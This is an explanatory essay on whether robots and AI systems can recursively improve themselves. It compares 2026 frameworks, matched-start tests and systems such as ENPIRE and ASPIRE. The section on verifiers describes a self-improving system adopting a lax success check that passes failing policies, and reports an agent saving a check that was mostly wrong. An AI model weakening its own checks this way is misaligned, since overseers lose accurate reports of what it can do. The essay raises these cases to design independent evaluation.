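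These examples are good evidence that hardware is not the only obstacle, but they don't show that an AI system could replace the operator. A surgeon who operates through a robot has been handling objects since infancy, and Moravec's paradox suggests that much of this skill is very hard to program. An AI system could have complete knowledge of engineering and still lack the skill to handle objects.

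Binder could reply that such a system wouldn't count as AGI. Operating a machine from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could operate a robot. This definition of AGI makes his conclusion hard to deny, but a software explosion might not produce AGI in this sense.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore make rapid progress in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while its physical skills improve much more slowly for lack of data. Chan and colleagues also accept that an AI system might surpass people in some fields of research but still be worse at handling objects.

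A faster research loop might reduce this need for data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even narrow AI systems that do research could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. A robot with such an algorithm might need ten attempts to learn a new grasp, where today's robots need thousands. It would still need those ten, because it cannot work out how slippery a particular cup is by reasoning alone. AI research could therefore greatly reduce the practice robots need to learn physical skills, though by how much is unknown.

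Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A reader who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This is fair, since Binder asks what would follow from AGI and leaves open whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

### Would a software explosion need robots?

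A software explosion would not need robots to start. It would run on existing chips and power stations, and people could keep building more at the usual pace.

The supply of chips could still cut a software explosion short. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much, because researchers can sometimes predict a large model's behaviour from much smaller ones.

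Cunningham and colleagues add that some improvements to algorithms help only at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. AI researchers could then keep making discoveries, but AI would not become more capable until somebody built more data centres.

Robots could help with this by making chips and building power plants. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to speed up the intelligence explosion in this way, and Chan and colleagues mention that AI might advance robotics far enough to automate chip production. But robots would probably come too late to help a software explosion that stalled in its first year or two. In Binder's model, electricity generation would take about four years to double even if AGI arrived today and investment poured into automation. Robots would not remove political obstacles either.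 Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Some research also requires experiments outside a computer. In biology, for example, AI systems may have to wait for cells to grow. Robots could run more of these experiments at once, but this wouldn't make any single one faster. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu said that the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as "horsepower explosion" would be for the industrial revolution, because many things besides power changed at the same time. If he is right, machines, materials and experiments would have to advance alongside AI before it could transform the world.

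At the start, robots depend on AI more than AI depends on robots. A robot needs capable AI to control it before it can do useful factory work, while AI companies can rely on people to build what they need. AI will depend more on robots later if its progress requires chips and power faster than people can supply them. But growth in the number of robots doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Binder describes robots multiplying even though he explicitly assumes that AI does not improve itself to superintelligence.

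### How far the software loop has got

AI companies have already automated a large part of their own research. AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code approved at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own tracking, AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

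The 26 per cent is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If AI did a quarter of a team's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the team would work about a third faster. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. People are also still better at some of the hardest tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

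Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to accelerating without outside help. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15 per cent more productive.

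The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have meant a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

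They therefore conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but their threshold depends on uncertain numbers. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while one of the other estimates they list is tenfold. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, their formula would give a threshold of about 7 per cent a point, below the estimated 9 per cent. Slower progress would raise the threshold.

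The average of 9 per cent may also hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

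## What would show that a robot has improved the way it improves?

A robot can get better at a task for months without getting any better at learning. Suppose a robot arm picks up 60 per cent of cups after one month of practice and 75 per cent after two. The arm may simply have had more of the same training. To show that the training has improved, researchers must compare the new training with the old on robots that start from the same point.

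### Five places to repair a missed grasp

When a robot arm keeps missing the same grasp, the fault might be in any of several parts of the system. Luo and colleagues match each part with a different repair.

The arm's policy may never produce the motion that would save a slipping cup. A person can take over when the cup slips, and the policy can then train on the correction. Alternatively, the arm's model of contact may classify a light touch as a secure hold. Engineers can refit the model to new recordings of touches that held and touches that slipped, which gives the policy a more accurate simulation to train in. Or the arm may have recovered from this failure before but not saved the successful movements, so the repair is to add them to its stored skills.

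None of these repairs changes how the arm learns. The learning procedure determines which attempts the arm collects, how it scores them and how it trains on the scores. Suppose its reward program counts an attempt as a success whenever the cup leaves the table, even if the cup is sliding through the fingers. With more practice, the arm would learn to lift cups badly. Correcting the reward program would change what the arm learns from every later attempt.

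Luo and colleagues use the word "improver" for whatever revises the learning procedure. It may be a person, a fixed rule, a search program or a learned model. A coding agent that makes that correction could record which visual sign revealed the slip, when the corrected reward was valid, and whether the arm then learned better. These records are its repair knowledge. The improver has itself improved if they help it write better rewards for new failures, such as a drawer handle that slips out of the gripper.

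The same software can belong to different parts of the system, depending on its use. Zhou and colleagues make this point about world models, as does *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A model that the arm consults before it moves is part of how it acts, while one that only generates practice for the policy is part of how it learns. Routine updates to a learning component do not change the learning procedure. An arm that refits its success detector after every round, always by the same method, has not changed how it learns.

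### A robot as a series of generations

Zhou and colleagues express the difference mathematically. They describe a robot after k rounds of practice and improvement as a generation:

S_k = (Θ_k, H_k, Φ_k, D_k)

Θ stands for the learned models, H for the harness, Φ for the improvement procedure, and D for the store of experience and feedback. The robot performs tasks with Θ and H. The improvement procedure has three stages: Adapt changes the harness, Train changes the models, and Ver (the verifier) decides which changes to keep. Φ therefore covers both what Luo and colleagues call the learning procedure and what they call the improver.

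In each round the robot performs tasks and adds the records to its store, which turns D_k into D_(k+1). The improvement procedure then produces the next generation:

(Θ_(k+1), H_(k+1), Φ_(k+1)) = Φ_k(Θ_k, H_k, Φ_k; D_(k+1))

Φ_k appears twice on the right, as the procedure being applied and as one of its inputs, which makes recursion possible. In ordinary robot learning, Φ_(k+1) is the same as Φ_k. The arm's models may change in every round, but it always trains them the same way. If imitation stops improving the grasp and the system switches its own Train stage to trial and error, Φ has changed, and later rounds start from the new version.

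On this basis, Zhou and colleagues define *physical self-improvement* by three conditions:

1. The improvement procedure makes at least one change to the models or harness that later generations keep, and no person writes into the models, the harness or the procedure.
2. The gain depends on changes that draw on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator.
3. The last generation scores higher than the first on an independent test.

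*Physical recursive self-improvement* sets a stricter standard. The procedure must also be able to change its own stages, and later rounds must be able to use those changes. Given the same starting generation, experience and budget, each updated procedure must produce a better robot than the previous one does, and this advantage must hold across tasks.

Neither definition covers a correction that the arm makes during one attempt but does not retain, or a change based only on the predictions of a learned world model. Results from a physics simulator do count, so a robot could meet both definitions without ever touching a real cup. Luo and colleagues, however, accept only physical systems as direct evidence of physical recursive self-improvement.

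### Why a verifier must not judge its own revision

The independent test in these definitions is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or alter. Zhou and colleagues call it the independent evaluator. It is outside the system, unlike the verifier, which works inside it and decides in every round which changes to keep.

Suppose the arm's verifier accepts a new policy if the arm lifts the cup in at least eight of ten attempts. This is a fair test of a change to the training, because the change doesn't affect the standard. Now suppose the system proposes a new verifier that counts an attempt as a success whenever the fingers touch the cup. Almost every policy would pass, so the new verifier would be doing very well by its own standard, even though the arm would still be dropping cups.

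Researchers could judge the new verifier by running two copies of the arm from the same starting point. One copy would keep the changes the old verifier accepts, and the other would keep those the new verifier accepts. The independent evaluator would then score both arms. The number of changes each verifier accepts is irrelevant to this comparison, although a lax verifier may also let dangerous changes through.

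Luo and colleagues report a simulated experiment, SEAR, that shows the damage a bad check can do. One agent wrote and saved a success check that passed 699 attempts and was wrong about 91 per cent of them. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two similar runs without the check reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. Three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

An outside test can also become less independent if its scores guide the revisions. In the simulated benchmark RLE-Bench, coding agents improved on the tests they could query but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden tests that varied the conditions. Researchers can also overfit to a hidden test, though more slowly, if they keep using its scores to choose between revisions. They then need fresh tasks for the final comparison. Scores on new tasks can't be compared with old scores, so researchers must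 either retest the earlier generations or compare all generations on a fixed subset of tasks.

### Six levels

Zhou and colleagues grade systems by what they change and where the gain appears.

| Level | What the system changes | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing that lasts, or only with people's help during improvement | Not applicable |
| L1 | Models or harness | Same task |
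| L2 | Improvement procedure as well | Same task |
| L3 | Models or harness | Other tasks |
| L4 | Improvement procedure as well | Other tasks |
| L5 | Improvement procedure as well | Other tasks, and each new procedure beats its predecessor in a matched test |

A higher level does not always mean more recursion. An L3 robot may never have changed its learning procedure, whereas an L2 robot has. Even L4 shows only that the robot changed its procedure and got better across tasks. The new procedure might be worse than the old one, and the gain might come entirely from extra practice. Only L5 rules this out, and Zhou and colleagues found no robot that had reached it.

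The levels also depend on what counts as a different task. Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it requires. Grasping a cup from a table is the same task as grasping one from the top of a cabinet, but taking one out of a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot must also open the door. Using the same skills in a different order also counts as a different task.

### Where the three schemes disagree

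Han and colleagues use four levels. L0 is adaptation that disappears at the next reset, and L1 is a lasting gain in capability. At L2, the system revises part of its own learning process and uses the revision in later learning. L3 requires a test in which the revised process produces larger gains than the old one when both start from the same point and have matched resources.

Luo and colleagues distinguish kinds of claims rather than levels of improvement. A system may act better, it may retain something that helps a later learner, or its learning procedure may become more effective. They count none of these as recursion, which requires two further links. The first, R1, is that knowledge from earlier repairs makes the improver better at revising learning procedures. The second, R2, is that the improved improver uses that knowledge to help produce a still better version of itself.

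Han and colleagues use "improver" for what Luo and colleagues call the learning procedure. L3 also has two meanings, skill across tasks in one scheme and a verified improvement in learning in the other. The following table applies the three sets of rules to five cases.

| Case | Zhou and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person corrects an arm while it learns, and it grasps better afterwards | L0 | L1 | Better behaviour |
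| An arm rewrites its own reward program and grasps better, but nobody tests the old program alongside | L2 | L2 | Better behaviour |
| In a matched test, the new reward program trains better grasps of unfamiliar cups than the old one | L2 | L3 | Better procedure |
| A coding agent that never changes keeps writing better training code, and matched tests on other tasks confirm it | L5 | L3 | Better procedure, no recursion |
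| The same, but the agent learns from its repairs and uses this to improve itself | L5 | L3 | R1 and R2, if controlled tests confirm both |

HIL-SERL is a real case of a robot learning with a human helper. A person demonstrates tasks and corrects the robot while it learns by trial and error. Luo and colleagues count it among the best-supported examples of better behaviour on hardware, but Zhou and colleagues place such systems at L0 because they want the higher levels to credit only autonomous improvement. Han and colleagues record human help separately from the level. Their approach is better for studying how robots learn, but that of Zhou and colleagues is more useful for judging whether people are becoming less involved in the robots' improvement, which is the concern behind a robotics singularity.

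A more fundamental disagreement is whether a procedure improves itself when the coding agent that edits it stays the same. Zhou and colleagues think it does, because they count an agent that edits the training code as part of the improvement procedure. Luo and colleagues see a fixed improver that makes a series of better procedures without getting better at making them. Progress could still be fast, but it would depend on the agent's fixed ability.

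Under all three schemes, better performance does not show better learning. Each scheme's test for better learning requires a common starting point, equal resources and a judge that the system cannot influence. The schemes come from 2026 preprints, so their levels and terms may still change.

### Two procedures, one starting point

To test whether a robot arm's new training procedure is better than its old one, researchers can copy the arm's models, harness and stored experience, so that both copies start with the same success rate, say 40 per cent, on tasks neither has practised. They train one copy with the old procedure and the other with the new one, with the same limits on robot time, computing and human help. If the copies then score 60 and 66 per cent on those tasks, the old procedure added 20 percentage points and the new one added 26.

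Han and colleagues write the gain from a procedure φ as

G(φ) = J(robot after training with φ) − J(robot before training)

where J is the score on the unseen tasks. The advantage of a revised procedure φ′ is the average of G(φ′) − G(φ) over many starts, tasks and runs. A positive average is not enough on its own. If the old procedure reduced the arm's success from 40 to 30 per cent and the new one reduced it to 35, the advantage would be five points, although both made the arm worse. Han and colleagues therefore also require the new procedure to produce a gain of its own.

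The test has two proposed versions. In the first, both procedures receive the same data, which shows how well each learns from it but cannot detect whether one has become better at choosing what to practise. In the second, each procedure collects its own data within the same limits, so better choices about what to practise can improve its results, but it is harder to tell whether the data or the training made the difference.

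In physical trials, an arm that returns to the same pose may still have warmer motors than before, so researchers should assign the procedures at random within each robot and time period. They can use a third copy that does no learning to check whether conditions have drifted. They must also count rejected revisions, failed trials and resets, since a procedure may look efficient only because nobody counted its discarded attempts. Starting from several different robots also helps, because a revised procedure may work only with the one it was developed on.

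Even a clear improvement in test results does not show that the robot was responsible for it, because a procedure that an engineer had rewritten by hand could pass the same test. Researchers therefore need version records showing that the system itself produced the revision, kept it and used it.

### A test in two rounds

A matched-start test compares learning procedures. Luo and colleagues propose a two-round test to find out whether the improver has also become better.

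In round one, researchers compare two versions of an improver, such as a coding agent that writes reward programs, one from before it learned from a set of repairs and one from after. Both versions receive the same records of new failures, the same tools and the same budget. Each produces a learning procedure that trains a fresh copy of the same robot. R1 holds if the later version's robot does better.

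In round two, the later version revises itself. It does this once with the knowledge it gained from the repairs and once with that knowledge withheld. Each of the two resulting improvers again produces a learning procedure, which trains another fresh robot. With invented success rates, a positive result might look like this:

| Improver | Success rate of the robot it leads to |
|---|---|
| I0: original | 60% |
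| I1: after learning from repairs | 66% |
| C: revision of I1 with that knowledge withheld | 67% |
| I2: revision of I1 with that knowledge | 71% |

If J(I) is the success rate of the robot that improver I leads to, the two links require

R1: J(I1) > J(I0)

R2: J(I2) > J(I1) and J(I2) > J(C)

The comparison with I1 rules out revisions that change nothing or do harm. The comparison with C shows whether what the improver had learned mattered. If C also reached 71 per cent, the self-revision would have worked, but the improver would have done just as well without that knowledge.

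If the knowledge sits in a separate memory, researchers can easily withhold it by restoring an earlier copy. But if it is spread through a neural network's weights, restoring the earlier weights also changes the improver, which is supposed to stay the same. Luo and colleagues leave that case unsolved for R2. The new failures must also be of kinds that the improver has never learned from, because otherwise it could succeed by reusing an old fix.

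Luo and colleagues estimate that each repetition of the test would require four robots and about 1,200 training attempts. They take the figure of 300 attempts per robot from FIERCE, an earlier robot-learning experiment, and assume that simulation has already narrowed each improver's proposals to one. At a minute per attempt, the training comes to 20 hours. The estimate leaves out resets, final evaluation and repetition with other kinds of failure, any of which could take longer than the training. A well-equipped laboratory could still run the test.

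Researchers have run a similar comparison on software. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of the results. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made every modification, but continued when improved agents made them. Luo and colleagues consider this the closest analogue of R2 they found. However, the same agent both solves the coding problems and makes the modifications, so getting better at coding directly helps it improve itself, whereas a robot arm that gets better at grasping cups does not get better at writing reward programs as a result.

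### Recursive gain without an explosion

A robot could pass all these tests and still improve very little in the end. Suppose the original procedure raises an arm's success from 40 to 60 per cent within its budget, a gain of 20 points. The first revised procedure achieves a gain 10 per cent larger, the next adds 5 per cent to that, the one after it 2.5 per cent, and the advantage keeps halving. The gains are 22 points, then 23.1, then 23.7. The product of all the advantages is

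1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

However many revisions follow, the procedure ends about 21 per cent above its start, and the arm never gets past about 64 per cent. Yet each procedure scores higher than the one before, so if the gains held across tasks, this would be physical recursive self-improvement as Zhou and colleagues define it. Their introduction says that at L5 each update yields "a larger gain than the previous one", which could be read as requiring acceleration, but their formal definition requires only a higher score.

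The outcome depends on how quickly the advantage shrinks. The table gives the strength of the procedure as a multiple of the original.

| Revisions | Advantage halves each time | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 1.67 | 13,781 |

The middle column has no ceiling, but the procedure needs about 620 revisions to double in strength, or 12 years at one revision a week. A constant advantage of 10 per cent gives exponential growth, but only until the twelfth revision, when the arm in this example would reach 100 per cent success. Faster-than-exponential growth would require the advantages to increase or the revisions to come at ever shorter intervals, and none of the three schemes includes either.

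Small advantages also take a long time to confirm. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 9,300 test attempts with each arm to distinguish the original procedure's 60 per cent from its successor's 62. At a minute an attempt, that is six and a half days of continuous testing per arm. To confirm the 2.5 per cent advantage of the third revision, they would need about 109,000 attempts with each arm, or two and a half months.

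## How far have robots come in improving their own skills?

Robots can now practise some narrow physical tasks until they almost never fail, sometimes within an hour. People still set up the practice, and in most systems they also demonstrate the task, correct mistakes or reset the scene. In a few recent systems, AI coding agents rewrite the robot's training code or add to its stored skills. No study has yet shown that such a system gets better at improving itself.

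### Two early loops

RoboCat, a general policy for robot arms that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, produced part of its own training data. People demonstrated a new task, RoboCat trained on the demonstrations and practised alone, and DeepMind added recordings of the practice to the training data for the next version. Luo and colleagues explain that failures were useful too. If the arm put a block in the wrong place, the recording still correctly showed how to put a block in that place.

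DeepMind reported that an early version of RoboCat succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts at unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and that the final version more than doubled this rate. The final version had also trained on a wider range of tasks, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from data RoboCat generated itself. Its training method stayed the same throughout. On the scale that Han and colleagues use, this is L1, a lasting gain in skill.

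Eureka, from the same year, automated the writing of reward programs for robot training, which engineers usually do by hand. A language model wrote several of these programs for a simulated robot, and a separate policy was trained with each. The model then used the training statistics to revise the most successful program. Its developers reported that Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

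Eureka fits L2 on the same scale because it revised the way a robot learns, but it did so only in simulation. Its successor, DrEureka, also searched for rewards in simulation and put only the finished policy on a real robot. Neither system changed the language model that wrote the rewards.

### Practice on real robots

The company Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to train its policy π*0.6 on the experience of real robots. The robot works on a task, and a person takes over when it makes a mistake. A second neural network then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action was than what the policy usually does in that situation. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the advantage as an extra input, so that it can favor good actions when it is later put to work.

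Physical Intelligence tried RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The company reports that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. This is also L1, but Zhou and colleagues would put such a system at L0 because people correct the robot while it learns.

Smaller experiments show how quickly a robot can master a single task. The figures in this table come from the review by Luo and colleagues.

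| System | Real-robot task | Practice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConRFT | Eight tasks | 45 to 90 minutes | 96.3% on average |
| HIL-SERL | Inserting a USB plug | About five hours | 100% |
| Max-Q selective imitation | Inserting a USB plug | Half an hour | 99% |
| VLAC | Four tasks | Up to 200 attempts | From about 30% to 90% |
| RL Token | Installing a screw | Minutes to a few hours | From 20% to 65% |

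Another system, RL-100, succeeded in all 1,000 of its test attempts. Such success rates suggest that a robot can become reliable enough for factory work on a task it has practised, at least while its surroundings stay the same.

On the USB task, Max-Q selective imitation came within a point of HIL-SERL's result in a tenth of the time. Researchers found this better learning procedure, which is the kind a recursively self-improving robot would have to find for itself.

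### One cycle of ENPIRE

Eureka could revise its rewards quickly because its simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a similar loop on real robots. The system has eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. The tasks include pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, fitting a graphics card into its slot and cutting a zip tie.

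In the first of the work's two stages, people and agents build the safety limits, a routine that resets the scene, and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. For the zip tie check, people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the program had to be. An agent wrote the program and tested it on labelled recordings that it could not train on. People assess what the agents build, and the agents cannot change it after that.

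In the second stage the agents work without people. One cycle of the pin task runs as follows:

1. The reset routine picks up a pin and holds it above a hole, so that practice starts at the hardest part of the task.
2. The policy tries to insert the pin, choosing a new movement 30 times a second. The gripper's force has a limit, so a bad contact makes the arm stall instead of breaking something.
3. The success check looks at the alignment of the pin, its depth in the hole and the force on the arm, and gives a score of 1 or 0.
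4. The system saves the arm's movements, the video and the score.
5. The agent studies these records, consults the research literature and forms a hypothesis about what is holding the policy back.
6. The agent edits the training code, retrains the policy and tests it on the robot.
7. The agent shares its code with the other seven, which can copy the change, combine it with their own or ignore it.

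| | In the pin task |
|---|---|
| People provide | The goal, the robots, the basic software, example recordings and judgements of the reset routine and success check |
| Agents may change | The learning method, its settings, the training code and any control programs they write |
| Fixed during practice | The safety limits, the reset routine, the success check and the language model behind each agent |

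In one run, the largest gain came from penalizing the policy for straying too far from demonstrated actions while it learned by trial and error. This raised the agents' average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later ideas added much less, partly because the success rate was by then close to 100 per cent. For example, a different batch size added 0.9 points and a correction to the controller added 1.3.

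The goal was 50 successes in a row. One robot took more than an hour and a half to reach a near-perfect success rate, and eight robots took about 40 minutes. The larger team was therefore little more than twice as fast, and total robot time rose from about one and a half hours to more than five. The agents in the larger team spent more of their time reading one another's work, which left the robots idle more often. The agents' use of the language model also grew faster than the number of robots.

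Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99 per cent, but they allow the robot up to eight tries before counting an attempt as a failure. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44 per cent of single tries would reach 99 per cent within eight. The tries aren't independent, because the robot can react to what went wrong. Still, a factory that needs the pin in the hole on the first try should not expect a 99 per cent success rate.

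The experiments also show how much harder the real world is than a simulator. Three coding agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, all learned to push the T-shaped block in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot.

ENPIRE fits L2 on both Zhou and colleagues' scale and Han and colleagues' scale, because the agents revise the training procedure and then use the revised version. It is less certain whether the new procedures teach better. The agents' instructions allowed them to reuse trained policies and data from earlier ideas, so a later idea could benefit from practice under an earlier one. The matched tests in the previous section would rule this out.

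The agents also summarized what they had learned from the pin task, and other agents used the summary when they started on the graphics card. This could be a first step towards an improver that learns from its own repairs. Confirming this would require the two-round test that Luo and colleagues propose.

### ASPIRE's library of repairs

A robot can also keep what it learns as written advice. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ENPIRE, describes a coding agent that writes programs for a robot, finds out why they fail and saves the repairs in a library.

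In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table but never reached it. The agent's records showed that the robot had located the radio correctly, but its route planner had rejected every destination as too close to the table. The agent wrote a routine that tried approaching from other sides. The library entry describes this failure, when to expect it and how to deal with it, so that agents can use the same advice for other objects and tables.

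Before a skill joins the library, a fresh agent tries the original task with it, and the system keeps the skill only if this agent also succeeds. The system never repeats this test, though some skills may become outdated or misleading as the library grows. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such skills can worsen performance on individual tasks.

The library helps with new tasks. An agent that had built up a library on 90 short simulated tasks wrote programs for longer, unfamiliar ones and succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts without further debugging, compared with 4 per cent for an earlier coding system. Success also rose as the library grew from 0 to 25, 50 and 90 source tasks, which is a fairer comparison because the agent was the same. In simulation, this fits L3 on the scale of Zhou and colleagues, because the harness improved, the gains extended to other tasks, and the improvement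 procedure did not change.

Lu and colleagues also gave three skills from simulation to an agent programming a real robot with different arms and software. The token counts measure how much text the agent processed before its program first worked or its budget ran out.

| Task | Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
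| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

The savings are large, but the 20 attempts test only the finished programs. An agent might do much better or worse if it debugged the same task again, and three tasks are too few to average out that luck.

In another experiment, ASPIRE learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with two real arms. It failed in its first session, which lasted 51 minutes, and solved the cube in the next two. The average time per turn of a face fell from 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3. Some of this drop may have come from spreading the time needed to inspect the cube's colours over more turns, since the first session had 3 turns and the last had 25. A person gave the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between sessions.

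### How much of the improvement is the robot's own?

Some of ASPIRE's gains came from better language models released by an AI company. Lu and colleagues replaced the language model and kept everything else the same, starting each time with an empty library. On ten simulated tasks with rearranged objects, success was 56 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 91 per cent with Opus 5 and 99 per cent with Opus 5.5. This supports the view that progress in general AI will carry over to robots, at least in simulators. A robot's rising success rate can therefore be a poor measure of self-improvement, since the rise may come from a new language model.

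Extra practice can also be mistaken for self-improvement. When Lu and colleagues reran five difficult tasks with the complete library, success across all 20 tasks rose from 74.6 to 82.2 per cent. But the agent also did more debugging during the reruns, so the library may not account for the whole gain.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to separate these effects. In simulation, a coding agent either repaired its previous program for a robot or wrote a new one from scratch. Repair won all eight comparisons. When the agent that started from scratch could also make several attempts and keep the best, repair won five comparisons and lost three. In three further comparisons, an agent that received the old program without the test results showing where it had failed still achieved most of the gain. The gain came mainly from having a decent program to start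 from, and information about its failures added only a little.

Other evidence suggests that past experience matters more. In PhysRSI-eval, a simulated benchmark that Luo and colleagues describe, agents revise their code and notes after each scored attempt. On six tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts during rounds four to six. When the researchers withheld everything from earlier rounds, it succeeded in 3 of 36. This result is compatible with the earlier finding because Astra lost its previous code as well as its notes on what had gone wrong.

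### Why more practice can stop helping

An experiment by Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), which Luo and colleagues summarize, suggests that a robot's skill is limited by more than the time it has to practise. Policies for five simulated and two real tasks trained on data that robots had collected by themselves. The extra data brought modest gains that soon levelled off, and some policies got worse over two to four rounds of collection.

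The likely reason is that a robot mostly records what it can already do. Suppose an arm succeeds whenever a cup stands upright and fails whenever the cup lies on its side. A thousand more successes with upright cups would teach it almost nothing. Practising with fallen cups wouldn't solve the problem either, because the arm would have no successful movement to record. Mirchandani and colleagues found that, on two of their tasks, human demonstrations helped more when they started from situations where the robot had failed. Data that the robot itself collected from those situations brought no comparable benefit.

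A robot can get round this if something other than its current policy supplies the missing movements. In an experiment called PLD, researchers trained two specialist policies to pick up a cube, and both reached a 100 per cent success rate. Each specialist then supplied the same number of successful recordings, 200, to train a general policy. One general policy succeeded in all 30 test attempts and the other in only 16. The better recordings came from a specialist that took over after the general policy had been moving the arm for a while, so they showed how to recover from the positions that the general policy gets into.

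Newer systems try to choose their data more carefully. *AdaRSI* (2026) first improves the robot's harness, then collects demonstrations only for the steps that remain unreliable. It trains a temporary copy of the policy on each new set of data and keeps the set only if the copy improves. According to Bai and colleagues, EmbodiedRSI keeps several competing explanations of a failure and chooses the physical experiment that best distinguishes them. Its developers report 71.3 per cent success on a real robot, but they ran no control to separate learning from picking the best of several attempts.

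### Mistakes about success

A robot that practises alone must also be able to detect when it has succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, observes that robots have learned best from their own data where success is easy to detect. Early large-scale projects concentrated on grasping because a robot can detect an object between its gripper's fingers more easily than it can detect whether a shirt is neatly folded.

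Many developers now use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, to assess from a recording whether a robot's attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 collections of robot data. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures; guessing scores 0.5. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact between parts.

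Automatic detectors are more likely to mistake failures for good examples on tasks that the robot does badly, which are the tasks it most needs to learn. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the detector judges 77 per cent of both successes and failures correctly. It will accept about 15 of the 20 successes, but also about 18 of the 80 failures, so more than half of the recordings that the robot then treats as good examples are failures. If the robot had succeeded in 90 of the 100 attempts, only about 3 per cent of the accepted recordings would be failures.

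Navasardyan and colleagues found that the real detectors also tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous, and that longer reasoning did not fix this bias. Detectors trained specifically on robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general models. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene improved the best detector by about two percentage points.

Checks can also mark a success as a failure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about a quarter of failed attempts involved a success rule that was missing from the robot's instructions or contradicted them. In some of these cases the robot may have done what it was told.

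*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of judging a robot's behaviour and concludes that judgements that are quick and use few resources tend to be less credible. ENPIRE's pin check is probably more reliable than a general video judge because it also uses force and depth, but a person had to help build it for that one task. This limits how far a robot can extend its own training, because practice on a new task needs a new check.

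### The missing sense of touch

Brooks argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that the leading humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. They train robots on videos of people at work, which show where the fingers go but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. Brooks pointed out that AI learned to handle speech and images only after engineers spent decades finding good ways to record and process them, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

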